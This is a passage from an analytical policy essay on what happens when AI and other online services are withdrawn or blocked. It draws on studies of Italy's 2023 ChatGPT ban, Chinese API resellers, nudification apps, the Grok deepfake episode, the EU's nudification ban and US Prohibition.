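Which of these five options users have depends on how the service disappeared. Circumvention and resale work only while the service is running somewhere. Nobody could get round the suspension of Fable 5, because Anthropic had switched it off worldwide. When a single country blocks a chatbot, people there can try all five.

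Many people respond in more than one way. A programmer might use an approved rival at work and the blocked service at home. Counting hours or messages is therefore more accurate than counting people.

### A calculation of remaining harm

The numbers here are an illustration and do not describe any real service. Suppose that a share k of the original use continues elsewhere after a withdrawal, and that each hour of it does h times as much harm as an hour on the old service. If the harm before the withdrawal counts as 1, then

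remaining harm = k × h

If 40 per cent of use continues after a withdrawal and each hour does 1.5 times the harm, total harm is 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 of its original level, a fall of 40 per cent. If 65 per cent continues at 1.6 times the harm, the total is 0.65 × 1.6 = 1.04, a slight rise even though more than a third of the use has stopped. Total harm is unchanged when h = 1/k, where k is the share of use that continues and h is the harm per hour relative to the original service. The more use continues, the smaller the increase in harm per hour needed for the withdrawal to raise total harm.

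If users scatter to several places, each place needs its own k and h, and the results are added together. Someone who gets around a block is still using the same product, so h is usually about 1. A legal rival with better safeguards could have an h well below 1.

An average k can mislead if some users are more vulnerable than others. Suppose vulnerable users account for a tenth of the hours but half of the harm. All of their use continues, as does a third of everyone else's. The share of use that continues is still 40 per cent, but those hours used to cause two thirds of the harm. If each of those hours now causes one and a half times as much harm as before, remaining harm is 1.0, the same as before the withdrawal.

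Lost benefits should be counted separately from harm. When k is 0.4, users give up 60 per cent of their use, and what remains may be worse or take longer to get. A 40 per cent fall in harm may justify that loss if the harm was serious, but may not if it was slight. When k is 0.65 and h is 1.6, harm rises and users also lose some benefits, so there is no trade-off.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

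On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced a block on ChatGPT, saying OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a massive scale to train its models. OpenAI cut off users in Italy, answered the authority's concerns and restored access on 28 April.

ChatGPT's withdrawal from Italy is the best-measured withdrawal of an AI service so far, largely because GitHub time-stamps what programmers do in public projects. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. It reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50 per cent in the first two business days and then recovered.

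That figure refers only to releases, meaning finished versions of a program that other people can download, and not to programming as a whole. On an average day, about 2.4 per cent of the developers in the comparison published a release, and the ban lowered Italian developers' daily chance of doing so by 1.2 percentage points. The drop appeared only among users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile, and even their total activity on GitHub did not fall measurably. Some Italian firms probably published software a few days late.

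Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked for signs that Italians were getting around the ban, using the other EU countries to estimate what Italians would have done without it. On an index from 0 to 100, Italian searches about VPNs were 52 points higher than expected on the first working day and averaged 21 points higher over the working week. The number of people using the harder-to-detect connections to Tor, a network that hides a user's location, rose by about 9 per cent, while ordinary Tor use barely changed.

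Searches for VPNs fell back within days. The economists think Italians had found a way to access ChatGPT by then, but searches would also fall if people had given up. The data don't link VPN searches to later use of ChatGPT.

### Why later studies got different answers

A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced their paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). They studied more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and found no significant overall change in output, so the 50 per cent figure is no longer their main estimate. Bonabi and colleagues, who studied the whole ban, found the 6.4 per cent fall in coding activity already described.

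| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Part of the ban covered | First five working days | First four working days | All four weeks |
| Overall result | Releases down about 50% for two days, total activity unchanged | No significant change in output | Coding activity down 6.4% |
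| Newer accounts | No significant fall in releases | About 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days | Down 15.2% |

The 2024 paper did find one overall loss. Italian developers became less likely to close issues, which are bug reports and requests on a project. The daily chance fell by about a third, from only 1.4 per cent, though the evidence is weaker after correcting for the many outcomes tested.

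The studies disagree most about beginners. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that people with newer accounts did more without ChatGPT and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. They suggest that inexperienced programmers had been losing time to wrong answers they could not spot. Bonabi and colleagues found the largest losses among the newest quarter of users, who had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended.

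Bonabi and colleagues attribute the difference to the length of time studied. Software projects go through cycles of design, coding and testing, so a few days may be too short to see the damage. This explanation is reasonable, but their weekly figures don't support it very well. The largest drop, about 8 per cent, came in the first week of the ban, the week the 2024 paper studied.

Other differences must matter too. The 2024 paper mainly measured whether a developer did anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues added up every code change, so a drop from eight changes to five would show up only in the second method. That can't fully explain the different results either, because Kreitmeir and Raschky got broadly similar results when they used totals. The papers also use different comparison countries and define beginners differently. The 2024 paper counted everyone who had joined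 since 2017 as a beginner, which was about half the sample. Running both methods on the same data would show which of these choices explains the difference.

### Where did Italy's ChatGPT users go?

The studies measured work, so they provide only hints about where people went. They also conflict on which chatbots were available. Kreitmeir and Raschky say Italians could still use Claude and Google's Bard, but according to the launch dates Bonabi and colleagues collected, Bard did not reach the EU until July 2023 and Claude did not reach Europe until May 2024. If those dates are right, Italians who lost ChatGPT had fewer legal chatbots to turn to than they would today.

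Developers did have GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes code as a programmer types. Bonabi and colleagues tested whether people switched to it by comparing projects in programming languages that Copilot fully supported with projects in languages that it did not. Coding activity fell by 5.2 per cent in the supported languages and 8.5 per cent in the others. They conclude that few people switched. The difference is too small to be reliable, but switching would produce a smaller fall in the supported languages, so some developers may well have moved to Copilot. The study's figures on learning new languages suggest otherwise.

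Their check on VPNs is less convincing. They repeated the analysis using only the first week of the ban, assuming few people would have started using a VPN by then, and got similar results. But Italian interest in VPNs peaked on the first working day of the ban. If many developers bypassed the block, the true loss from being without ChatGPT was greater than 6.4 per cent.

Access probably differed between work and home. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many companies forbid VPNs on their networks, so employees may have lost ChatGPT at the office but kept it on their own laptops.

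Nobody measured the harm that worried the Italian authority, the misuse of personal data. An Italian who reached ChatGPT through a VPN still sent it the same kind of information as before, so for that person h was about 1. The ban mainly got OpenAI to change its practices, which did not depend on how many Italians stopped using ChatGPT in April.

### Pornography sites and age checks

Better figures exist on where people go when an American state restricts pornography. Louisiana started the trend in January 2023 with a law that requires adult sites to check visitors' ages. Sites have to use government-issued identification or a commercial checking service (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*). *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026) counts 25 states with active laws by January 2026. The Supreme Court upheld Texas's law by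 six votes to three in June 2025, so these laws are likely to last.

The laws do not ban pornography for adults, but Pornhub and some other large sites chose to block everyone in the states with these laws, much as Chinese chatbot companies removed characters for adults as well as children. Other sites ignored the laws and stayed open.

Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, followed the browsing of individual people. They worked out what happened to every 100 hours that users had spent on the top adult sites before the restrictions:

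| Hours | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | Already on sites that never restricted access, and stayed there |
| 30 | Continued on the blocked sites through a VPN |
| 10 | Moved from the blocked sites to sites that ignored the law |
| 10 | Stopped |

Total time on adult sites fell by only about 10 per cent. Half of the original use was unaffected because it was on sites that did not comply. Of the hours on sites that blocked access, three fifths continued through a VPN, a fifth moved elsewhere and a fifth stopped.

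In the calculation of remaining harm, these figures give a k of 0.8 for the blocked sites. If an hour through a VPN does the same harm as before, remaining harm is 0.6 plus 0.2 times the harm of an hour on a site that ignores the law. The blocks therefore reduced harm unless an hour on those sites is at least twice as harmful as an hour on the blocked ones. That is possible, since a site that ignores one law may ignore others, but Brown and colleagues measured time, not harm.

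The laws were also meant to protect children, and an average across all browsing can't show whether children stopped more often than adults. A 15-year-old without a bank card may find a VPN harder to get, or teenagers may be better than their parents at finding free ones.

*Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of measure matters. It compared Google searches in states that had passed an age-verification law with searches in a weighted mix of states that had not. Three months later, searches for the largest site that complied were down 51 per cent, while searches for the largest site that did not comply were up 48.1 per cent and searches for VPNs were up 23.6 per cent.

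The 51 and 48 per cent figures have different starting points, so subtracting one from the other does not give the change in total use. Lang and colleagues think that overall consumption probably fell, which agrees with the browsing data. However, the 51 per cent drop probably exaggerates how many people left the complying site. Google is likely to assign a search made through a VPN to the VPN's apparent location, so a user who got round the block would look like one who had stopped. A chatbot company that counted only its visitors from a blocked country would also overestimate how many users had left.

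### Closing one pirate site or many

Danaher, Hersh and colleagues compared three rounds of pirate-site blocking in Britain in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (2020). In 2012, internet providers blocked only The Pirate Bay. Its users went to other pirate sites and to VPNs, and did not increase their use of legal services. When the providers blocked 53 sites in 2014, piracy fell and the affected users increased their use of legal subscription services by between 7 and 12 per cent. Blocking 19 sites in 2013 had a similar effect.

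A user who loses one of many pirate sites can find another in a minute. When dozens disappear at once, paying for a subscription starts to look easier than searching. The same probably holds for AI companions or image generators, provided people have a safer legal product to move to, as British film fans did.

Closing a single site can also make the next closure harder. *Catch Me If You Can* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2018) examines the German police's 2011 shutdown of kino.to, a popular site for streaming unlicensed films. Users quickly switched to other unlicensed sites and barely increased their use of legal ones. No single site dominated any longer, so the authorities would have had to close several to have the same effect again.

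### A block from both sides in China

Mainland China is the largest example of what happens when AI services that many people want to use are blocked for a long time. It is not strictly a case of withdrawal, because ChatGPT and Claude have never been officially available there. OpenAI and Anthropic refuse customers in mainland China, and Chinese law also requires companies to register an AI service before offering it to the public.

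Chinese authorities and American AI companies have both been tightening restrictions on access for years. In 2024, the South China Morning Post reported that China's Cyberspace Administration and local authorities had punished several website operators for offering unauthorised access to services such as ChatGPT. That July, OpenAI began blocking requests from other companies' software in countries it does not support. More recently, Anthropic started asking some customers for a government-issued photo ID and a picture of themselves. Osawa's *Anthropic's ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* describes a Beijing start-up founder who suddenly lost access to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the same week, though he was not sure why.

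China has plenty of legal alternatives to American AI models, many of them cheap and some very good. *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Chinese developers still want the American models because they are better at coding. Legal alternatives reduce demand for a blocked service only among people who find them good enough.

In 2026, the Chinese authorities moved against resellers. A Shanghai reseller known as Guapi announced in May that he was closing. Police had held him for 37 days on suspicion of obtaining access to AI models illegally, and he expected a conviction. *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* ("Is this money-for-nothing business cooling off?"; China News Weekly, 2026) reports that he had handed over his proceeds and could not refund customers who had paid in advance. Other resellers closed quickly when they heard the news.

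On 8 June, the Ministry of State Security publicly warned developers that some resellers operated without proper qualifications, stored users' data with little protection and might leak or sell it. Wholesalers also began asking would-be resellers for an official internet licence. The crackdown had its intended effect on at least one reseller, who told the magazine that he was building a new platform with only authorised models, which would cost more but be more reliable.

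The market as a whole survived. Team Cymru, a security company, searched for servers that pass Chinese users' requests to American AI models. It confirmed 10,867 in eight days of scanning data and later raised the count to more than 80,000, according to Markovic (2026) on the security news site Help Net Security. The first 10,867 were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11 per cent of them, so no single firm could shut most of them down.

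These are counts of servers, not users or businesses. The higher count may be due to a longer search by Team Cymru rather than more resellers, and there is no comparable figure from before the arrest in Shanghai. Resale was still widespread in September, but it could have been more widespread without the crackdown.

Some sellers make little effort to hide. In October 2026, The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* described an ordinary office building in Beijing's technology district where, according to one occupant, six of about 30 tenants sold access to Claude and other models. This is one person's account of one building, but sellers who feared arrest would probably not rent offices there.

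### Why the black-market price is lower

South African cigarettes more than tripled in price during the 2020 ban. But resold access to Claude costs as little as a tenth of the official price, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off*. Some advertisements in China News Weekly offered it for 3 or 7 per cent of that price.

Policing raises resellers' costs too, as in Becker and colleagues' model, but many avoid paying for what they sell. Some use stolen accounts or resell free trials. Others secretly swap in a cheaper model, or earn extra by selling customers' conversations to companies that train AI. Starting up costs only 2,000 to 5,000 yuan ($300 to $750), so a newcomer can easily replace a reseller who closes.

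Policing therefore can't rely on high prices to deter buyers, as it partly did with alcohol and tobacco, but it could still deter them in other ways. For example, a customer whose reseller disappears with a prepaid balance may decide the discount was not worth it.

### What buyers get from a reseller

The low price also means buyers often get a worse service than the official one. For *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) bought access from three popular resellers and ran the same tests on the resold models and the official versions.

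Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82 per cent of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google and about 37 per cent through the resellers, so its error rate rose from about 16 to 63 per cent. If the harm were bad medical advice and grew in proportion to the errors, h would be almost 4. A withdrawal would then increase harm if just over a quarter of the use moved to such resellers.

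This was the largest gap in the study, and it comes from one model and one kind of question. The safety results were more mixed. Zhang and colleagues scored how harmful the replies from resellers' products were, and the scores ranged from slightly below the official version's to nearly double.

One explanation is that buyers did not always get the model they paid for. The researchers compared the pattern of answers from 24 model offerings across the three resellers with that of the genuine models, and 11 did not match. This kind of test is not proof, but it suggests that some customers who think they have got round the block are using a cheaper model from another company.

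Resellers can also cause harm that the official service did not. China News Weekly describes a test of more than 400 resellers by a research group that includes Liu Hanzhi, a doctoral student at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Nine inserted malicious code into their answers, and one took cryptocurrency from the researchers' wallet. Few resellers did anything this blatant, but a programmer who runs malicious code without reading it could lose control of the computer.

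Cheated customers have little hope of compensation. Of the 17 resellers that Zhang and colleagues identified, 15 belonged to individuals who gave no verifiable identity, and four had already closed. People who never bought anything may also be misled, because researchers used these 17 services in 187 academic papers, and some published results about a named AI model may describe a different one.

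Even an honest reseller weakens the provider's safeguards. Several customers share a connection, and the provider sees only the reseller's server. It can't tell whether a customer is 14, or whether the person who asked about painkillers today is the one who wrote about suicide yesterday. Dangerous use, one of the reasons for keeping some countries out, is also harder to spot. In September 2026, American security agencies warned that Chinese AI companies were copying American models by collecting their answers in bulk. Team Cymru found traffic consistent with this but could not read the messages, so it could not say who had sent them or why.

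## Can an AI model be withdrawn once people hold copies?

When a person runs a downloaded model at home, nobody can end their access by closing an account, as a provider can for a reseller's customers once it finds the reseller's account. The developer can still delete the official download, which makes the model harder for new users to get.

Most of the evidence on whether a copied model can be withdrawn concerns nudification apps, AI tools that turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Many of these apps run on open-weight models, and governments and companies have spent years trying to get rid of them. The people they harm, mostly women and girls, never chose the product. Lakatos, in *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, cites a Save the Children survey in Spain in which one in five young people said they had been the target of a fake nude before they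 turned 18. A regulator considering an AI companion has to weigh the harm against what its users would lose. For nudification apps, that loss carries very little weight because it is the enjoyment of people who make fake nudes of others.

### What deleting the download changes

People who already have the model file notice no change. New users have to find a copy that somebody else has uploaded and trust that the uploader hasn't tampered with it. Apps that download the model from its official address can't be installed until somebody changes that address.

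The developer also stops fixing faults and adapting the model to new hardware, so after some years it becomes awkward to run. This would matter a good deal to a business that wants an up-to-date coding model, but hardly at all to someone who wants fake nudes, because an old model that makes convincing pictures will go on making them.

Deleting the original also leaves modified versions in place. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model, training it a little further on chosen pictures, and publish the result as a new file. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reports that people have made tens of thousands of such variants of open image models to produce intimate images without consent. A full recall would have to find all of these variants too.

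A model's persistence, meaning whether working copies still exist, is therefore almost impossible to end. Its reach, meaning how many people use it, is easier to reduce. Early face-swapping models took a lot of technical skill and often gave poor results. Software that hides the model behind an upload button brought in ordinary users. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) counts over 200 dedicated tools, built on open models, that let a person with no technical knowledge make a fake nude within minutes. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of an anonymous message board where people trade these images, also finds that ready-made web apps substantially lower the technical barrier.

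Many of these apps are hosted services, even when they run an open model. The operator rents the computers, collects the money and could switch the app off, but does not want to. The authorities therefore have to work through the companies the operator depends on.

### DeepNude in 2019

DeepNude was a $50 program that digitally removed clothes from pictures of women, and buyers ran it on their own computers. It worked only on women because its training data contained nobody else. After an article on the technology site Motherboard made it famous in June 2019, its makers took it down. The BBC's *App that can remove women's clothes from images shut down* quotes them as saying, "The probability that people will misuse it is too high." They also said they had "greatly underestimated" demand, according to *'DeepNude' app to 'undress' women shut down after furor* (2019).

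DeepNude survived even though its makers quickly and voluntarily stopped supplying it, which is about as much as any developer could do. Within days, people were sharing cracked copies. The Register's *DeepNude's makers tried to deep-six their pervy AI app* (2019) reports that some developers had begun taking the program apart to build improved versions or release it as open source. Ding and colleagues report that DeepNude had over 95,000 active users, so many people might still have had a copy.

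Withdrawing DeepNude may still have reduced its use, since many curious people probably gave up when the official site disappeared, though nobody measured how many used the pirated copies. The copies may also have mattered little in the long run, because recalling every one would not have prevented the later wave of cases in schools. *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*, from Indicator, a news site about online deception, dates that wave to 2023, when general-purpose image models made it possible to target anyone from a single photo.

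### When a model-sharing platform removes its listings

People who fine-tune image models usually publish them on dedicated platforms with a search box and a place to ask for help. In the spring of 2025, one major platform tightened its rules as a new American law on intimate images approached, and in May it banned content depicting real people. Card companies stopped processing its payments at about the same time, and it turned to cryptocurrency, according to *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026).

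The platform could delete a listing, but anyone who had already downloaded the model could upload it somewhere else. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro counted posts on other sites and did not track the models, so we cannot tell from their figures how many reappeared. A model reposted on an obscure site no longer comes with the platform's search box and instructions, and probably reaches fewer people. Someone who wants a model of a particular actress may still look for it, but a schoolboy who wants a picture of a classmate has no use for that model and would go to an app.

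### What happened after a major site closed

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro provide the best before-and-after measurement of a closure. They studied one of the largest sites for sharing fake sexual images, which opened in 2018, a week after Reddit banned a forum for such images that had more than 90,000 subscribers. The site shut down on 5 May 2025, a week after the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish such images and requires platforms to remove them on request. Its operators said it closed because a critical service provider had permanently ended its service.

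The researchers followed three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025. On each, they compared sections that contained fake sexual images with a mix of the site's other pornographic sections, weighted to match the earlier trend. They used the gap that opened afterwards as their estimate of the effect.

- On the first site, the section for fakes gained 737 posts and 111 newly active contributors a week more than expected.
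- On the second, the section for AI-generated images gained 103 posts a week. The sections for fakes and for celebrities did not change significantly.
- On the third, a board where people request sexual images gained 3,294 posts a week. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts there, 86 per cent asked for AI-made fakes, mostly of private individuals such as girlfriends, coworkers and classmates.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that activity moved to other sites and did not fall. There is better evidence that it did not fall than that it moved. The closed site had 48,734 posts over about seven years, or roughly 130 a week. Unless it was far busier at the end, its displaced users can't account for most of the increase. The rise on the first site also began in March, before either the House vote or the closure.

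A simpler explanation for much of the growth is that AI tools kept improving. Better tools would have increased the number of fakes relative to other pornography even if no site had closed, and the comparison sections would not reveal this. Activity on the request board is also harder to interpret because the board had been offline for most of the second half of April and was still recovering. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of the closure from those of the new law or of British rules that began to apply in March.

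The study counts people who post, and the closure may have affected viewers differently. The closed site had been the top search result for celebrity sexual deepfakes. Someone who searched for a name out of curiosity may have found nothing after the closure, while regular contributors already knew where else to go. A smaller audience would be better for the women in the pictures, but nobody has measured whether the audience shrank.

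### Grok and the blocks of January 2026

Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X, is a hosted service, so xAI can switch it off. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress people in photographs, and it posted the results publicly in reply. Computer Weekly reports that AI Forensics, a research group, studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok between 25 December and 1 January. The group found that 53 per cent of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81 per cent of those people appeared to be women.

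X first responded on 9 January by limiting image generation to paying users (Ang, 2026, *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk’s Grok AI*). The feature still worked for anyone who paid. Indonesia and Malaysia then became the first countries to block Grok (Ng and Tarigan, 2026, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*). The Philippines announced a ban on 15 January. By that day, X had told the British regulator Ofcom that it had put measures in place to stop the Grok account from making intimate images of people (Ofcom, 2026).

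The blocks worked as a recall. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, notes that the three governments presented them as conditional, to be lifted once X and xAI obeyed local law and improved their safeguards. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted theirs within about two weeks, according to ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026). Indonesia announced on 1 February that it was restoring access, according to The News' *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026). The CADE Project's *Grok back online in Indonesia* reports that Indonesia had a written commitment from X and warned that it could reimpose the block after new violations.

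It is hard to say which government prompted X to act, because several were putting pressure on it at once. Indonesia and Malaysia had already cut off users when Britain's regulator, Ofcom, which could impose a large fine, opened a formal investigation on 12 January. That case has been much slower. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* shows that by August Ofcom had narrowed the inquiry to X's duties on illegal content and had not yet made a finding.

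It is also uncertain how much the number of images fell, because the AI Forensics figures cover only the week before the changes. Some of the demand clearly went elsewhere. In *(Don't) Look at This Photograph*, a report for the network-analysis company Graphika, Patane found that Grok was still recommending dedicated nudification services to X users, and linking to them, after X had acted against Grok's own production of these images.

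### How the apps stay online

Traffic to the dedicated services held up through 2025. Indicator found that ten of the leading ones received more than 10 million visits in October, 4 per cent more than six months earlier. One received about 2 million, over twice its earlier monthly average. Because the total rose so little, the other nine together probably lost visits, and some of that service's growth probably came from users switching from the others. A regular customer may account for dozens of visits, so these figures don't show how many people used the services.

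Reliable revenue figures are scarcer. Ding and colleagues describe a multi-million-dollar industry. One service told potential promoters that its referral scheme had earned people like them $2.6 million, but Patane could not verify this claim.

Most of these services rely on well-known companies. Lakatos reviewed 85 of them and found many using the same few suppliers:

| Type of company | How the services use it | Why losing it may not stop them |
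|---|---|---|
| Hosting and content delivery | Amazon or Cloudflare served 62 of 85 | Other hosts will take them |
| Log-in | Google's sign-on worked on 53 of 85 | Users can register another way |
| Payment | Some took cards through firms such as PayPal and Coinbase | Some buyers will pay in cryptocurrency |
| Advertising | Meta ran over 25,000 ads for them in 2025 | The most popular get visitors from adult sites |

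Indicator counted at least 9,156 ads for 11 AI nudifiers after 10 September. Removing them all would help less than readers might expect from that total. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* reports that the most popular services often depend on referrals from adult websites and seem to have steady repeat customers. Ads matter more for reaching people who were not looking for such a tool, including teenagers.

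Referral payments may be easier to disrupt. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) examined six Reddit forums about sexual AI images, where 1,543 of 17,386 users mentioned at least one commercial nudification app. People who discussed the apps were likely to share referral codes. Mentions of one app dwindled after its terms of service changed in October 2025, which suggests promoters quickly lose interest when conditions get worse for them. But most of the top ten promoters shared links to more than one app, so they could easily switch to promoting another.

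Platforms have also been slow to act on what they know. Patane describes a network of about 45,000 apparently automated accounts on X that had been advertising one service since April 2025. Researchers exposed the network in June and again in October, but it was still posting in February 2026. X could have removed it without any new law. The posts got almost no response, so the network may have brought in few customers.

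Lawsuits have so far covered only part of the market. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 websites in August 2024 and had sued the operators of 22 tools in total by February 2026, according to Mantzarlis (2026) in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*. That is about a tenth of the 200 or more tools in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, though the largest services matter far more than the rest.

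### The European ban

The EU's ban on nudification apps began to apply on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It goes further than a rule against sharing the pictures because it prohibits supplying or using an AI system that makes realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent (quoted in Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). A second prohibition covers child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

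The ban also covers general-purpose image generators. A provider may not put a system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against such material, for example abuse detection (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). The Commission is still consulting on what this means in practice, and its draft guidelines are open for comment until 8 January 2027 (Techkoll, *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag*, 2026).

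The ban will probably work best on companies like xAI, which have a great deal to lose from a 7 per cent fine and can change their products centrally. An anonymous operator outside Europe may never pay a fine, and the developer of an open model has to take only the measures that are reasonable given how it released the weights. The Act largely exempts personal, non-professional use, including by a person running a private copy at home, but criminal law can still punish that person for what they do with the pictures.

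Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, a policy brief from October, argue that most of the harm comes from small, often offshore sites, while the EU's strongest duties for online platforms apply only to the largest. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 of them, 46 of whom were women. Only eight of the 50 had manipulated sexual images online at the time. Another category, which included 22 of the politicians, covered "gateway" pages that put a politician's biography or portrait beside a link to a nudification app. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover those pages and the misuse of open-weight models. They also want hosts, app stores, payment firms and domain registrars to be legally required to check whom they serve.

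### What pressure on intermediaries can do

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro doubt that such measures would achieve much, because sites find other suppliers and turn to cryptocurrency. Their evidence is a weak test of this, because much of the activity they measured was free and run by volunteers, who do not need a card processor. A commercial app pays for computing every time it makes a picture, so losing card payments would hurt it more. The steady traffic of 2025 doesn't settle the matter either, because the large technology firms were still serving most of the apps.

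Acting against many services at once would probably work better than acting against them one at a time, as it did with pirate sites in Britain. The same few companies serve most nudification apps, so a few decisions could affect dozens of apps in the same week. The British blocks were also helped by the legal subscriptions that film fans could switch to, and nudification apps have no acceptable equivalent.

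An invented example shows why reach matters. Suppose that apps make 95 of every 100 fake nudes and private copies make the other five. If pressure on intermediaries halves the use of apps, and private copies then make 15 because some users learn to run a model themselves, the total still falls from 100 to about 63, even though no copy of any model has disappeared. The result would be worse if the users who moved to private copies were those who did the most damage, such as people who blackmail their victims.

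The firms also differ in how much other activity they would disrupt. A host that cuts off a nudification app loses one customer, but a code-hosting site that removed every open image model would also take those models away from artists and researchers. Payment firms and app stores can act against the service without removing the underlying model.

Search engines could help without finding anybody's copy. Shultz and colleagues recommend that search engines delete every result for a domain once its website has been taken offline. They found 26 members of the European Parliament whose names still brought up results from such websites, in some cases after authorities had seized the domain.

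## What if people disagree about whether the service is harmful?

The United States added Prohibition to its Constitution in 1919 and repealed it 14 years later. Both changes needed far more than a bare majority, so public opinion must have moved a long way in between. The economist Camilo García-Jimeno studied why. His explanation depends on separating the question of whether drinking is wrong from the question of what happens when the police try to stop it, which people often argue about together.

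### How voters learned what Prohibition cost

García-Jimeno (2016), in *The Political Economy of Moral Conflict*, built a model of how each city chose its level of enforcement and what its residents learned from the results:

1. Residents have a moral view of drinking, which hardly changes, and an expectation of how much crime a ban will cause, which can change quickly.
2. They vote on how much to spend on the police. People who object to their neighbours' drinking want more policing, and people who expect enforcement to cause crime want less.
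3. Policing shrinks the alcohol trade. Under a ban it also leads to killings, partly because bootleggers cannot take their disputes to court.
4. Residents compare the homicide rate with what they had expected and revise their beliefs.
5. The new beliefs change both their support for the ban and the next police budget.

In a 2011 draft of the paper, García-Jimeno used an equation for the extra crime that amounts to this:

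crime caused by the ban = s × (drinking without enforcement − drinking with enforcement)

Residents do not know s, the amount of crime that results from each unit of drinking the police prevent. If the police do nothing, they prevent no drinking, so residents cannot learn anything about s from that year's murders, even if there are many. A city can therefore learn how much crime a ban causes only by enforcing it.

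García-Jimeno estimated the model with data from 66 cities. The data on homicide rates and police spending covered 1911 to 1936, and the data on arrests for drunkenness ran to 1929. Residents' religions helped to estimate each city's moral views, since Baptists and Methodists mostly favoured Prohibition and Catholics and Lutherans mostly did not. The published paper attributes a 15 per cent increase in the homicide rate to Prohibition enforcement. As residents learned about this increase, cities enforced the law less, and the alcohol market recovered to 60 per cent of its former size.

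The 15 per cent figure depends heavily on the model. A simpler year-by-year comparison in García-Jimeno's supplement to the paper (2016) shows higher homicide rates in most of years six to fourteen of a ban, but none of these increases is statistically significant. Separate evidence that enforcement can cause killings comes from *Blind Tigers and Red-Tape Cocktails*, which studied South Carolina in the late nineteenth century, when the state took over the sale of alcohol. Homicide rose by about 30 to 60 per cent in the counties that enforced the law more vigorously.

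The 2011 draft, whose estimates differ somewhat from the published ones, also models a more polarised country, with stronger moral objections to alcohol and more people who wanted to drink. Opponents of alcohol would have voted for stricter policing, so residents would have learned about its effects sooner. Residents of the typical city would have reached their 1929 beliefs by 1923, or by 1921 with even greater polarisation. But the city would also have had 1.4 to 2.9 more homicides per 100,000 people in an average year of Prohibition, because voters with strong moral views were willing to tolerate more crime.

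In another simulation, voters have accurate expectations from the start. Cities would have cut policing to almost half the level the model otherwise predicts, and homicide would have been about the same. With no unpleasant surprise, opinion would have changed little and the ban might have lasted longer. A ban can last for years because hardly anyone enforces it, so a lasting ban has not necessarily worked.

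Experience of Prohibition did not turn everyone against it. About three quarters of counties had a majority for some kind of ban in referendums before Prohibition, but only 35 per cent did by the later votes. Yet a considerable share of the counties with the strongest moral objections to alcohol moved further towards Prohibition. Their residents may have objected to drinking too strongly for the crime to change their minds, or they may have seen less crime, since many of these counties were rural.

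The violence in this model has no close equivalent in AI, because people who resell access to a chatbot are unlikely to kill their rivals. An AI ban would instead cause harms like fraud, malicious code and lost work. Nobody publishes a yearly count of these for each city, so voters would probably learn about them more slowly than they learned about murders in the 1920s.

### The argument from users' choice

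People who oppose withdrawing a popular service often rely on an argument like this:

- Competent adults choose the service.
- Their choice is evidence that it benefits them.
- Any harm falls mainly on the people who choose it.
- Therefore, other people may not take it away.

The conclusion needs a moral principle to connect it to the rest of the argument. The usual one is the harm principle from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), under which society may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, not for the adult's own good. Mill applied it to the alcohol bans of his time and argued that a ban on selling drink really restricts the buyer. A government order to close a chatbot likewise restricts its users, who lose access to it.

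Some people reject the principle. Seat belt laws for adults are hard to justify under it, but most people accept them. A defender of user choice can reply that wearing a seat belt barely burdens the driver, whereas losing an AI companion can take away something central to a person's life. A defender who says this has given up the strict principle and is weighing benefits against harm, so the size of each matters.

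### Are the users competent adults?

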